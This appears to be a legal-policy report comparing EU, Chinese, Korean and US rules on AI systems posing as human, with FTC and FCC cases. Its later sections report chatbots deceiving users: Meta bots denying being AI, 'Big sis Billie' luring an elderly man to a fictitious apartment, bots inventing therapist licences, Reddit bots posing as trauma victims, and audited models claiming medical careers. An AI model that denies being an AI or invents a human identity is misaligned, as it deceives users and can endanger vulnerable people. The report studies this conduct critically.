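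It is still a useful precedent, because EU legislators have forbidden one kind of false identity outright, without requiring proof of a mental element or allowing a defence based on small print. But it applies only to traders dealing with consumers, so it does not cover a political campaign whose bots pose as ordinary voters.

For other lies about Anna, a regulator would have to use the directive's general ban on misleading practices, which covers both the shop and the chatbot's builder. The regulator would then have to show that the lie was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy or renew. The Commission also says that running on AI may be one of a service's main characteristics, which a trader must disclose before the customer signs up, even if the AI would be obvious once the conversation began.

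### China: companions and dependence

Five government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued China's rules on human-like AI in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full text into Japanese. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that don't offer such interaction, so they apply to Anna the counsellor but not to the shop's Anna.

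Providers must take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a natural person, even when this is obvious. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from AI.

The agencies weakened the notice rule while drafting it. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, the December 2025 draft would also have required providers to show that pop-up when a user first opened the service or logged in again, and to show similar reminders after two hours of continuous use. The final version drops the login pop-ups, and the two-hour reminder now only warns users about the time they have spent. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says this reminder applies to dependent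 users, but in the full text it applies to anyone.

The final rules are stricter about the relationship between the user and the AI. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and may not aim to replace users' social lives. They must identify minors and collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Chinese legislators have accepted the identity checks that worried Schliesser, at least for companion services. App stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

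Unless another law sets a penalty, a provider that breaks the Chinese rules usually first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, the authorities can shut the service down and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harmed someone's life or health. Only the closure would do a large company much harm.

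Customer service is still partly regulated despite this exclusion. 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which contains earlier rules on synthetic content, requires services that simulate people, such as chatbots, to carry a prominent label if they may confuse the public. Under 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, in force since September 2025, the label can appear in the chat window. China therefore has a general chatbot rule that depends on likely confusion and a companion rule that applies regardless.

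### South Korea: notice from the business that uses the AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A business that offers a product or service using generative AI must tell users so in advance. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that this duty falls on the business that deals with users, whereas the EU places it on the AI's developer. The Korean notice can be in the terms of service. The European Commission considers that insufficient on its own, so a business that discloses its use of AI only there might comply with Korean law but break EU law.

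Korea also exempts services that are obviously AI. Under its enforcement decree, this depends on the service's name, its screen and how it presents its output. The lawyer Kang Ji-won told 김 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"*, that the limits were unclear and that defining the exemptions was the most urgent fix. Businesses seem to agree, since 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the government's help desk by September concerned the transparency duties (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

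Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (about $20,300), and the government imposes them only on businesses that ignore an order to comply, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The government has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this grace period, but the law firm Shin & Kim says it suspends both those orders and fact-finding investigations.

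| | EU | China (companion rules) | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Who must tell people | The provider | The provider of the service | The business that offers the service |
| Exception if AI is obvious | Yes, very narrow | No | Yes, with unclear limits |
| Reminders | In riskier settings | When a user seems dependent; about time spent, every two hours | None |
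| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 200,000 yuan | 30 million won |

### Putting the duty on the builder and leaving out intent

Placing the duty on the provider, as the EU does, has practical advantages. A vendor may sell the same chatbot to thousands of shops, most of which have never read the AI Act, and one design decision can protect all their customers. An inspector can test the product once. The duty also works when the user is a private individual whom no regulator would pursue, such as someone who has an AI agent phone a restaurant. This approach is like requiring printer manufacturers to install software that blocks copies of banknotes.

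Article 50 may impose no duty on the person who decides to deceive. Suppose a vendor's chatbot introduces itself as AI, and a shop owner rewrites its instructions so that it claims to be a woman called Anna. The shop is a deployer, and Article 50(1) applies only to providers. The Commission expects a provider's notice to work whoever the deployer is, so the vendor may be in breach if the notice was easy to remove. The Commission also treats a company that modifies a system, for example with new training data, and launches it under its own name as a new provider, but does not say whether new instructions are enough. If they are not, the regulator can pursue only the vendor, even though it tried to disclose, and must leave the shop to the consumer authorities. Consumer law would not cover a political campaign that did the same thing.

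Another part of Article 50 may partly fill this gap. It requires deployers to label deepfakes, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the Commission's draft guidelines extended the term to realistic images of people who do not exist. On that reading, the counselling company would have to label an AI-generated photograph of Anna, but not the story about her divorce.

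Korea has the opposite problem, since a developer there can sell a chatbot that never discloses that it is an AI. A proposed bill described in 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, would make developers add machine-readable labels to AI output and make the businesses that use it add visible ones. The same division of duties would suit conversations. The provider would build in the disclosure, and a deployer who removed it or told the system to lie about being an AI would be liable.

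Because the Act doesn't require proof of intent, an authority can prove its case from the product and its conversations, without private instructions showing what the company wanted. All three versions of Anna would break the rule if the shop had built them itself. The drawback is that the Act, unlike British counterfeiting law, has no separate, more serious offence for deliberate deception. A company that planned the lie commits the same breach as one that forgot the notice, though it risks a larger fine.

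The rule also catches some people who mean no harm. Article 50(1) has no exception for art, so an artist who builds a chatbot to leave visitors wondering whether a person is replying must make it identify itself. The deepfake rule is lighter for artistic and satirical work. The position is less clear if a notice is displayed but Anna claims to be human in one conversation out of ten thousand. The provider's duty concerns how it designed the system, so a single lapse is probably weak evidence of a breach, and the authority would have to find out how often it happens.

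## US federal actions against fake profiles, fake messages and robocalls

No federal statute bans AI systems in general from passing as human, which is why Marcus wants Congress to enact one. But since 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued several companies that used computers to create fake people, including singles looking for a date and friends with a secret crush. It sued under the general federal ban on deceptive business practices. Like Maine's chatbot law, that ban doesn't require proof of intent, but unlike Maine's law, it applies only if the deception was likely to affect what the consumer did.

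### The federal test of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC explained how it decides whether something is deceptive, and courts have largely followed it. The test has three parts:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
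2. It was likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company aimed at a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect the consumer's decisions about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. A practice can be deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

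The third part is the hardest to apply to AI impersonation. Someone who asks the shop's chatbot Anna when a parcel will arrive would probably have asked the same question, and bought the same shoes, if they had known that Anna was a machine. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, so if Anna tells a customer "yes, I'm a real person", the shop has to show that customers didn't care. The FTC has to show that they did care if Anna merely has a friendly name. The FTC could easily show this for Anna the counsellor, because people who pay for a counsellor usually want a human one.

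Section 5 also gives the FTC limited power to obtain money from companies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use the provision it had long relied on to make companies repay their customers. The agency normally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 either. It can seek both repayment and fines if the company also broke a more specific rule or statute, though a fine requires proof that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that it was breaking the law. The most useful statute has been the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, which requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly and get the buyer's informed consent before charging. The FTC could often use it because many of the companies that invented people were selling subscriptions.

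### Dating sites with invented members

The FTC's first case against an online dating service concerned JDI Dating, an English company with 18 websites. As soon as users created a free profile, they began receiving messages that appeared to come from people nearby who wanted to meet. Replying required a paid membership, at $10 to $30 a month. Nearly all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that JDI called "Virtual Cupids", whose photographs and personal details imitated those of real members. The only notice was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page. The FTC (2014) thought users were unlikely to see this icon, let alone understand it.

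The FTC accused JDI of breaching section 5 by misrepresenting who had sent the messages, and ROSCA by renewing subscriptions without proper consent. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 to compensate customers. The settlement let JDI keep its Virtual Cupids if it clearly told potential members that they would hear from virtual profiles that were not real people. Like Harari, the FTC therefore treated a clear notice as curing the deception, though presumably few people who had read the notice would pay to answer a message.

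Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, used a similar method until August 2014. According to the FTC (2016), its operators attracted customers, including 19 million Americans, with fake profiles of women, and only paying customers could send messages. The FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia settled with the operators in December 2016. The judgment was for $8.75 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it once the operators paid $828,500. The states and the District shared another $828,500. These sums are a poor guide to the penalty for fake profiles alone, because the case was mainly about a data breach that had exposed 36 million users' accounts.

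Both companies had made the fakes themselves. In 2019 the FTC brought a different kind of case against Match Group, which owns Match.com. The FTC alleged that Match had advertised subscriptions by telling people about messages from accounts it had already flagged as probable scammers. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed those claims under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Match settled the remaining claims, under the FTC Act and ROSCA, for $14 million in August 2025 (Millar, 2025).

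Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it would probably obstruct a state that tried to punish platforms for failing to remove other people's bots, as Harari proposes. It is much less likely to protect a company that writes its own fake messages.

### NGL's fake friends

Users of the app NGL ("not gonna lie") post a link on Instagram or Snapchat that lets friends send them anonymous messages. Fewer than 1,000 people downloaded the app in the six months after its launch in December 2021, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024). The founders then began sending users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, such as "I miss you" and "I know what you did". The founders wrote more than 1,000 of these messages and sent them millions of times.

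Each message came with a button offering to show "who sent this", which led to a subscription that cost up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers never learned the sender's name. They got only hints, such as the type of phone and the time of the message, and some of the hints were false. Millions of people downloaded the app in June and July 2022.

After user complaints and press reports, NGL added a line to the fake messages saying that they came "from team NGL", with a heart. Co-founder Joao Figueiredo told colleagues that people would not take this to mean "it's a bot" and it still felt like a message they could reply to. He had earlier suggested making the fakes "way harder to find out". The FTC could have proved intent to deceive with evidence like this, though section 5 didn't require it.

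Figueiredo also noticed that users in countries where English is not the main language were more likely to quit the app, because messages in English were obviously fake. A current language model could write to each user in their own language.

The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney jointly sued NGL in July 2024, and the company settled at once. The FTC announced that NGL would pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 civil penalty to the District Attorney's office. NGL also had to keep under-18s off the app and stop misrepresenting who had sent a message. *NGL Labs Charged in Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2024) describes this last term as a ban on implying that messages are from real people. NGL admitted no wrongdoing.

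Refund claims opened in January 2026. Adults could apply if they had paid for a subscription between January 2022 and July 2024 and had incurred unauthorised charges, according to *$4.5M NGL Labs Settlement Ends FTC Case Over Alleged Fake Messages* (2026). People who were misled by fake messages but never subscribed could not claim anything.

### Why the prosecutors left out California's bot law

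The District Attorney brought two state claims against NGL, one under section 17500 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids false advertising, and one under section 17200, the Unfair Competition Law. To show that NGL's practices were unlawful, the District Attorney listed breaches of the advertising law, the FTC Act, ROSCA and a federal rule on children's data. The District Attorney did not cite California's 2018 bot law, although it was meant to be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law.

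NGL's conduct looks like what legislators had in mind when they wrote the bot law. The company hid the fact that a machine was writing and lied about the content, both to sell subscriptions, and its staff had written down what they were doing. One obstacle to using the bot law is that it covers only automated online accounts, and NGL's anonymous messages did not come from any visible account. The District Attorney also had little reason to try, because a violation of California's advertising law is easier to prove. That law applies if a company should have known that a claim was misleading, while the bot law requires two kinds of intent.

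At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the $500,000 that NGL paid covers 200 violations, a tiny fraction of the messages it sent.

### The Sendit case

The Justice Department filed a similar case for the FTC in September 2025 against Iconic Hearts, the company behind another anonymous messaging app, Sendit. The FTC alleges that the company wrote many of the messages itself, some of them sexual, and then sold a membership for up to $9.99 a week that promised to reveal the sender. According to the FTC, members who tried to identify the sender of a fake message got false information. It also says that more than 116,000 users reported being under 13 in 2022, and that the company collected their data without their parents' consent.

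Besides deception, the FTC accuses Sendit of unfairness for using fake messages on children and teenagers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. This test does not depend on what anyone believed, so a regulator could apply it to a companion chatbot that exploits a child, even if the child knows it is a machine.

MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026) reports that Sendit asked the court in February to dismiss the suit. Sendit argued that the FTC had copied allegations from the NGL case without facts to show that Sendit had sent invented messages to children under 13 to sell subscriptions. No ruling or settlement seems to have followed.

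### Devumi and the suppliers of fakes

Devumi, the company whose fake followers had alarmed California's senators, sold its customers the means to deceive others. The FTC counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, from customers including actors, athletes, law firm partners and investment professionals. A potential client who saw a lawyer's many followers might think the lawyer was more respected than they were, even though the client had no dealings with Devumi and the fake followers never communicated with anyone.

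The FTC argued that Devumi had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, which is itself deceptive under section 5. The argument resembles the English rule on instruments of fraud, but the FTC's claim doesn't require a rival trader with goodwill. In October 2019 Devumi's owner, German Calas, accepted a ban on selling social media influence and a judgment of $2.5 million, of which he had to pay $250,000. Devumi had settled with the attorneys general of New York and Florida earlier that year, according to Davis+Gilbert (2019).

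Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019) adds that thousands of Devumi's accounts reportedly used real people's personal details, so those accounts also impersonated specific people.

The FTC has since retreated from applying this theory to AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of supplying the means of deception, because one feature wrote detailed customer reviews with facts the user had never provided. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the FTC, then chaired by one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, cancelled the order. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a breach of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation.

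Fake followers have almost no honest use, but a draft review can help a real customer who then corrects the details. A company that sells ready-made human personas instructed to deny being software is closer to Devumi than to Rytr, but after the Rytr decision the current FTC may be slow to say so.

| Case | What was fake | Legal ground | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating, 2014 | Dating profiles and their messages | FTC Act, ROSCA | $616,165 |
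| Ashley Madison, 2016 | Profiles of women | FTC Act, state claims | $828,500 to the FTC and $828,500 to the states and the District of Columbia |
| Devumi, 2019 | Followers, subscribers, views and likes | FTC Act | $250,000 |
| NGL, 2024 | Messages from friends | FTC Act, ROSCA, children's data rule, two California laws | $5 million |
| Sendit, 2025 | Messages from friends | FTC Act, ROSCA, children's data rule | None yet |
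| Premium Home Service, 2026 | Local businesses and their reviewers | FTC Act, reviews rule, financial privacy law, Illinois law | None yet |

In every case the company invented people to make money, and the FTC usually had a second complaint about billing, children or data. None of the cases concerned a machine that passed as human while giving customers the service they had paid for. The materiality requirement partly explains this, since the FTC would have to show that those customers would have acted differently had they known. Agencies with limited staff also have good reason to start with companies that took money from teenagers.

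The fakes in these cases were also simple, since Devumi's fake followers were silent and NGL chose from prewritten messages. In September 2026, KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported Anthropic's finding that scammers had used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to 25,000 people. Such scams are already fraud, and the difficulty is finding the scammers.

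### The rule on impersonating businesses and government

Since April 2024, an FTC rule has forbidden people to pose as a business or a government agency, or to falsely claim a connection with one. The FTC acknowledged that this was already unlawful, but the rule lets it seek refunds and civil penalties. The rule covers a gang that phones a bank's customers pretending to be the bank, but not Claire, the bank's own voice agent, because Claire does speak for the bank.

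On the day it finalised the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI deepfakes as one reason. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would also make suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that others would use their goods or services for impersonation. The Supreme Court used almost the same words for suppliers in trade mark cases in *Inwood*.

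The proposal was mostly about copies of real people, but its definition of an individual appears to include fictitious people. On that reading, a company that falsely presented a chatbot as Anna, a divorced counsellor, would be posing as an individual, and the software company that sold it the persona could also be liable. This would bring federal law close to the ban Harari wants, though only in commerce and only where the pretence was material.

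The extension does not seem to have become law. The latest step appears to be a further notice that the FTC published in December 2024, which Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024* (2024) lists as a proposed rule. A petition also asked the FTC to narrow the existing rule to people who knowingly impersonate a business or agency, and the FTC took comments on the petition until February 2025, according to PRIA's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams*.

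### Reviews by people who do not exist

In 2019, on the day it announced the Devumi settlement, the FTC settled with Sunday Riley, a skincare company. The chief executive had told staff to create three accounts each on the website of the beauty retailer Sephora, hide their location, and always give the company's products five stars. The settlement required no payment, and two of the five commissioners voted against it.

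A rule in force since October 2024 lets the FTC seek civil penalties in such cases. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product, whether a person or an AI wrote the review. It also bans selling fake followers and views, as Devumi did. For many of these violations, the FTC must show that the business knew or should have known about the fakery. The rule is narrower than the EU's ban on traders posing as consumers, because the false claim must be material.

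The FTC first sent warning letters to businesses. Recipients had five working days to name the person responsible for their reviews and describe how they would comply, according to Near Media's *5-Star Fraud*.

On 11 May 2026 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company. The FTC alleges that the company posed online as thousands of local repair businesses, each with an address near the customer, and posted five-star reviews from invented customers to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) says the company employed no technicians and often failed to provide the repairs it promised. Minnesota filed a parallel suit the same day, according to GALA's *FTC and State AGs Target Reviews and Deceptive Business Listings*. The federal case was still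 pending in June.

Inside Privacy lists no federal claim under the impersonation rule, although the company posed as thousands of businesses. The lawyers may have thought that the rule protects only real businesses, or they may have had enough other claims. If the first explanation is right, it is another sign that American regulators find it easier to punish copying a real identity than inventing a fake one.

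### AI voices on the telephone

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers generally need the recipient's consent, which must be in writing for marketing calls. They must also say who is responsible for the call. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial, even if it sounds exactly like a live person.

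The FCC therefore avoided the question of resemblance. Claire's voice is artificial however natural it sounds, so nobody has to decide whether it would fool an ordinary customer. The person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, without proving any loss. That person need not be anybody's customer, so the Act protects some people whom most chatbot laws leave out. But its ban on artificial voices mainly covers calls to mobile phones and home lines, so a restaurant manager who answers an AI agent's call on the restaurant's landline would usually have no claim. The ban also does not apply when a customer phones a company and an AI answers.

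The Act also doesn't address machines posing as humans. A bank can have Claire phone customers who have agreed to automated calls, and nothing in the 2024 ruling requires her to say that she is a machine. Callers must name the business responsible, but the introduction "Claire from the fraud team at your bank" meets that requirement.

The ruling has also become easier to challenge. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A defendant can now argue that "artificial" meant something else in 1991, although a synthetic voice seems a straightforward example of an artificial one.

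The ruling came less than three weeks after the best-known AI robocalls. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them to save their votes for November. That September the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned the call, $6 million.

Kramer was fined because the calls falsely displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Federal law forbids callers to falsify caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, so he would have been liable for the same fine if he had hired an actor instead of using AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million because it had vouched for the number without proper checks.

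New Hampshire prosecutors did rely on the imitated voice, charging Kramer with impersonating a candidate as well as with voter suppression. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it.

These calls imitated a named person. If Kramer had invented a volunteer called Anna to give the same advice, the caller ID offence and the rules on artificial voices would still have applied, but the charge of impersonating a candidate would not. Unlike in the FTC's cases, no money was at stake, but the federal response was fast because Kramer had tried to keep people from voting.

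In August 2024 the FCC proposed a rule much closer to a ban on AI impersonation. Callers would have to say at the start of a call that they were using an AI-generated voice, and anyone asking for consent to automated calls would have to mention AI. The FCC also proposed an exception for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

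## Bots that deny being bots: Meta's chatbots and the Reddit experiment

In the Federal Trade Commission's cases over invented people, someone at the company usually knew the messages were fake. But a language model can claim to be human without being told to, even when it is labeled as AI on the same screen. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has had this problem with its chatbots since at least 2024.

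### "No AI here"

In late 2023 Meta added chatbots to its messaging apps that were loosely modelled on celebrities and used their photographs. The words "AI by Meta" appeared under each bot's picture, along with a disclaimer that AI generated the messages. In June 2024 the magazine WIRED reported on one of them, Max, which had the face of the chef Roy Choi. Asked whether it was an AI, Max answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love." The reporters pressed it repeatedly, but it did not admit to being an AI, according to an excerpt from their article in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 410.

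Meta spokesperson Amanda Felix replied that the company tells users that AI generates the messages, both at the start of a conversation and under the bot's name. Meta did not respond when WIRED asked whether it would make the bots more open within the chat itself.

Felix described the label accurately. But a person who asks a bot whether it is an AI has usually either missed the label or stopped trusting it. By the standard of *Norman v Bennett*, a line under the bot's name is less compelling than its direct answer to that question. Meta could probably still plead the label as a complete defence under Maine's law, while Washington's rule against contradicting the notice covers exactly what Max did. A prosecutor who had to prove intent would have needed to find out whether Meta told Max to deny being an AI or the model generated the denial on its own while playing a chef.

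In January 2025, people came across other Meta profiles with invented lives. One of them, Liv, presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that critics called this "digital blackface" because most of the programmers were white. The committee thought Meta had just released Liv, but a Meta spokesperson said the accounts came from a test launched in 2023 and were "managed by humans", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta says the crappy AI bots going viral this week*. If the human management was substantial, the accounts might have fallen outside California's 2018 law, which covers only accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated.

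Another profile, Brian, admitted to a reporter that it had taken "a shortcut with the truth". When she asked about profit, Brian added that Meta hoped virtual companions would raise engagement and advertising revenue, especially among older users (Fortune, 2025). This answer is poor evidence of what Meta intended, because a language model asked a leading question tends to produce a plausible answer, and nothing suggests that Brian had access to Meta's business plans. A court would need the company's own documents, as the FTC had in the NGL case.

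Users can also make such characters with Instagram's AI Studio. When a reporter pressed some of these bots for their credentials as therapists, they invented licence numbers, practices and degrees, according to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*.

### Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree from New Jersey, had cognitive problems after a stroke. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a persona Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the bot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He set off in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead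 users and result in real-world harm*.

His family released the messages to show that a small "AI" label had not stopped him from believing the invitation, according to *Meta Revises AI Chatbot Guidelines Following Fatal Lure of Elderly User*, Particle.news' summary of the Reuters investigation. His daughter Julie said she could understand a company trying to hold a user's attention, perhaps to sell something, but "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane".

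Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, declined to comment on the death and stressed that Billie does not claim to be Kendall Jenner. That would answer a complaint about impersonating a named person, but Wongbandue's mistake was thinking Billie was a woman he could visit. That mistake would have been just as dangerous if nobody had heard of Jenner.

Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which allowed romantic role-play with minors. Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent" with company policy. Meta deleted the passages on minors and kept those allowing romance with adults, according to Particle.news. Neither summary mentions a new rule against a bot claiming to be real.

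This case is hard for any law built around a reasonable person. The *Weber* test for forged banknotes depends on what would deceive an honest and sensible person, and a sensible person who had read the label might well have known that Billie was software. The FTC would consider a reasonable member of a vulnerable group only if Meta had aimed the bot at that group. California's 2018 law would not apply, because Billie was not trying to sell anything or win a vote. A rule that forbids bots from claiming to be human would apply no matter whom the bot was likely to fool. It would also cover the address, because claiming to have an apartment implies being human.

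This death shows that a person can lose far more to AI impersonation than the price of a subscription, even when the bot is free, though one case is not enough to tell how often labels fail.

### The experiment on Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

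From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers assigned each new post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. In the third, a model wrote in the forum's style after being trained on replies that had earned deltas, which users award to replies that change their view. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content before it appeared.

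The team commented on 1,061 posts and then dropped those that users later deleted, which left 478.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI in the forum's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Using personal data was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it made almost no difference. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in total.

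The gap between AI and human replies is large, but the comparison was not randomised. The team assigned posts at random only among the AI treatments, and the human figure covers everybody who replied, including people who made little effort. To address this, the researchers also ranked the AI against individual users. The personalised replies did better than 99% of all users and 98% of the experts, who were people with many past deltas. The loss of more than half of the posts is harder to correct for, because persuaded posters may have been more or less likely to delete their posts. A delta also takes little effort to give, and the team did not ask posters a month later what they believed.

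More importantly for a ban on AI impersonation, no group of posters knew that the replies came from an AI. The experiment shows that AI replies persuaded people who took them for human, but it cannot show that seeming human was the reason.

Some of the replies depended on a false identity. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum's users, reports that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. An argument from experience carries weight only if the speaker had the experience. The researchers reported that nobody on the forum voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit had removed some of the accounts, but 13 were still active when the moderators published a list of them.

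### Complaints and consequences

The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule on AI content but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologise publicly and advise against publication. They also objected that the team had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics commission had approved, to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

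The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities beforehand. It said it had no power to stop publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. Retraction Watch learned that the commission's recommendations had not been binding and that the researchers had ignored some of them.

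Outsiders were harsher. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so participants must be told about the risks, even low ones.

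Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said this was their own choice, and Reddit said it had improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

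So the sanctions came from an employer and a platform. Few of the laws on undisclosed bots would have applied. California's 2018 law did not cover the accounts because they were not selling anything or seeking votes, and Maine's did not because they were not dealing with consumers. A team that repeated the experiment in the EU today could try to rely on the AI Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. An offence modelled on the British counterfeiting rules would cover the experiment, because the researchers intended readers to take the accounts for people. Unlike the Reddit users, the participants in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests had agreed to take part.

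The moderator who spoke to Retraction Watch thought the accounts also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, since they had claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault. Under that interpretation, "impersonation" includes posing as an invented person, a definition American lawmakers have been slow to adopt.

### Do models admit to being AI?

Journalists had shown that bots could claim to be human before researchers measured this systematically. In 2024 WIRED tested a customer-service voice bot from the company Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office to a patient named Jessica. The Assembly committee notes that the bot was instructed to disclose that it was an AI, yet a tester easily got it to claim to be human. It assured the tester that "Jessica won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". OpenAI's voice bot, in a similar scenario, consistently said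 that it was not human.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a larger audit, Diep asked 16 openly downloadable models about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With neutral instructions, the models mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of responses. When the instructions gave them a profession and a human career, the rate fell to 36.2%. It was 60% for a financial advisor and 24% for a neurosurgeon, and some models described medical school and years of surgical training. Diep did not ask the models directly whether they were AI, so a response that didn't mention it was not necessarily a lie. But a patient who asked the same question and was told about medical school would have been misinformed.

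Diep also tested a remedy on the neurosurgeon persona. A general instruction to be honest raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. An instruction to answer honestly about its own nature, which still let the model keep the role, raised disclosure to 66.6%, leaving a third of the answers without any. Adding this sentence costs a company nothing, so its absence would be good evidence of carelessness under a standard like Washington's "reasonable measures".

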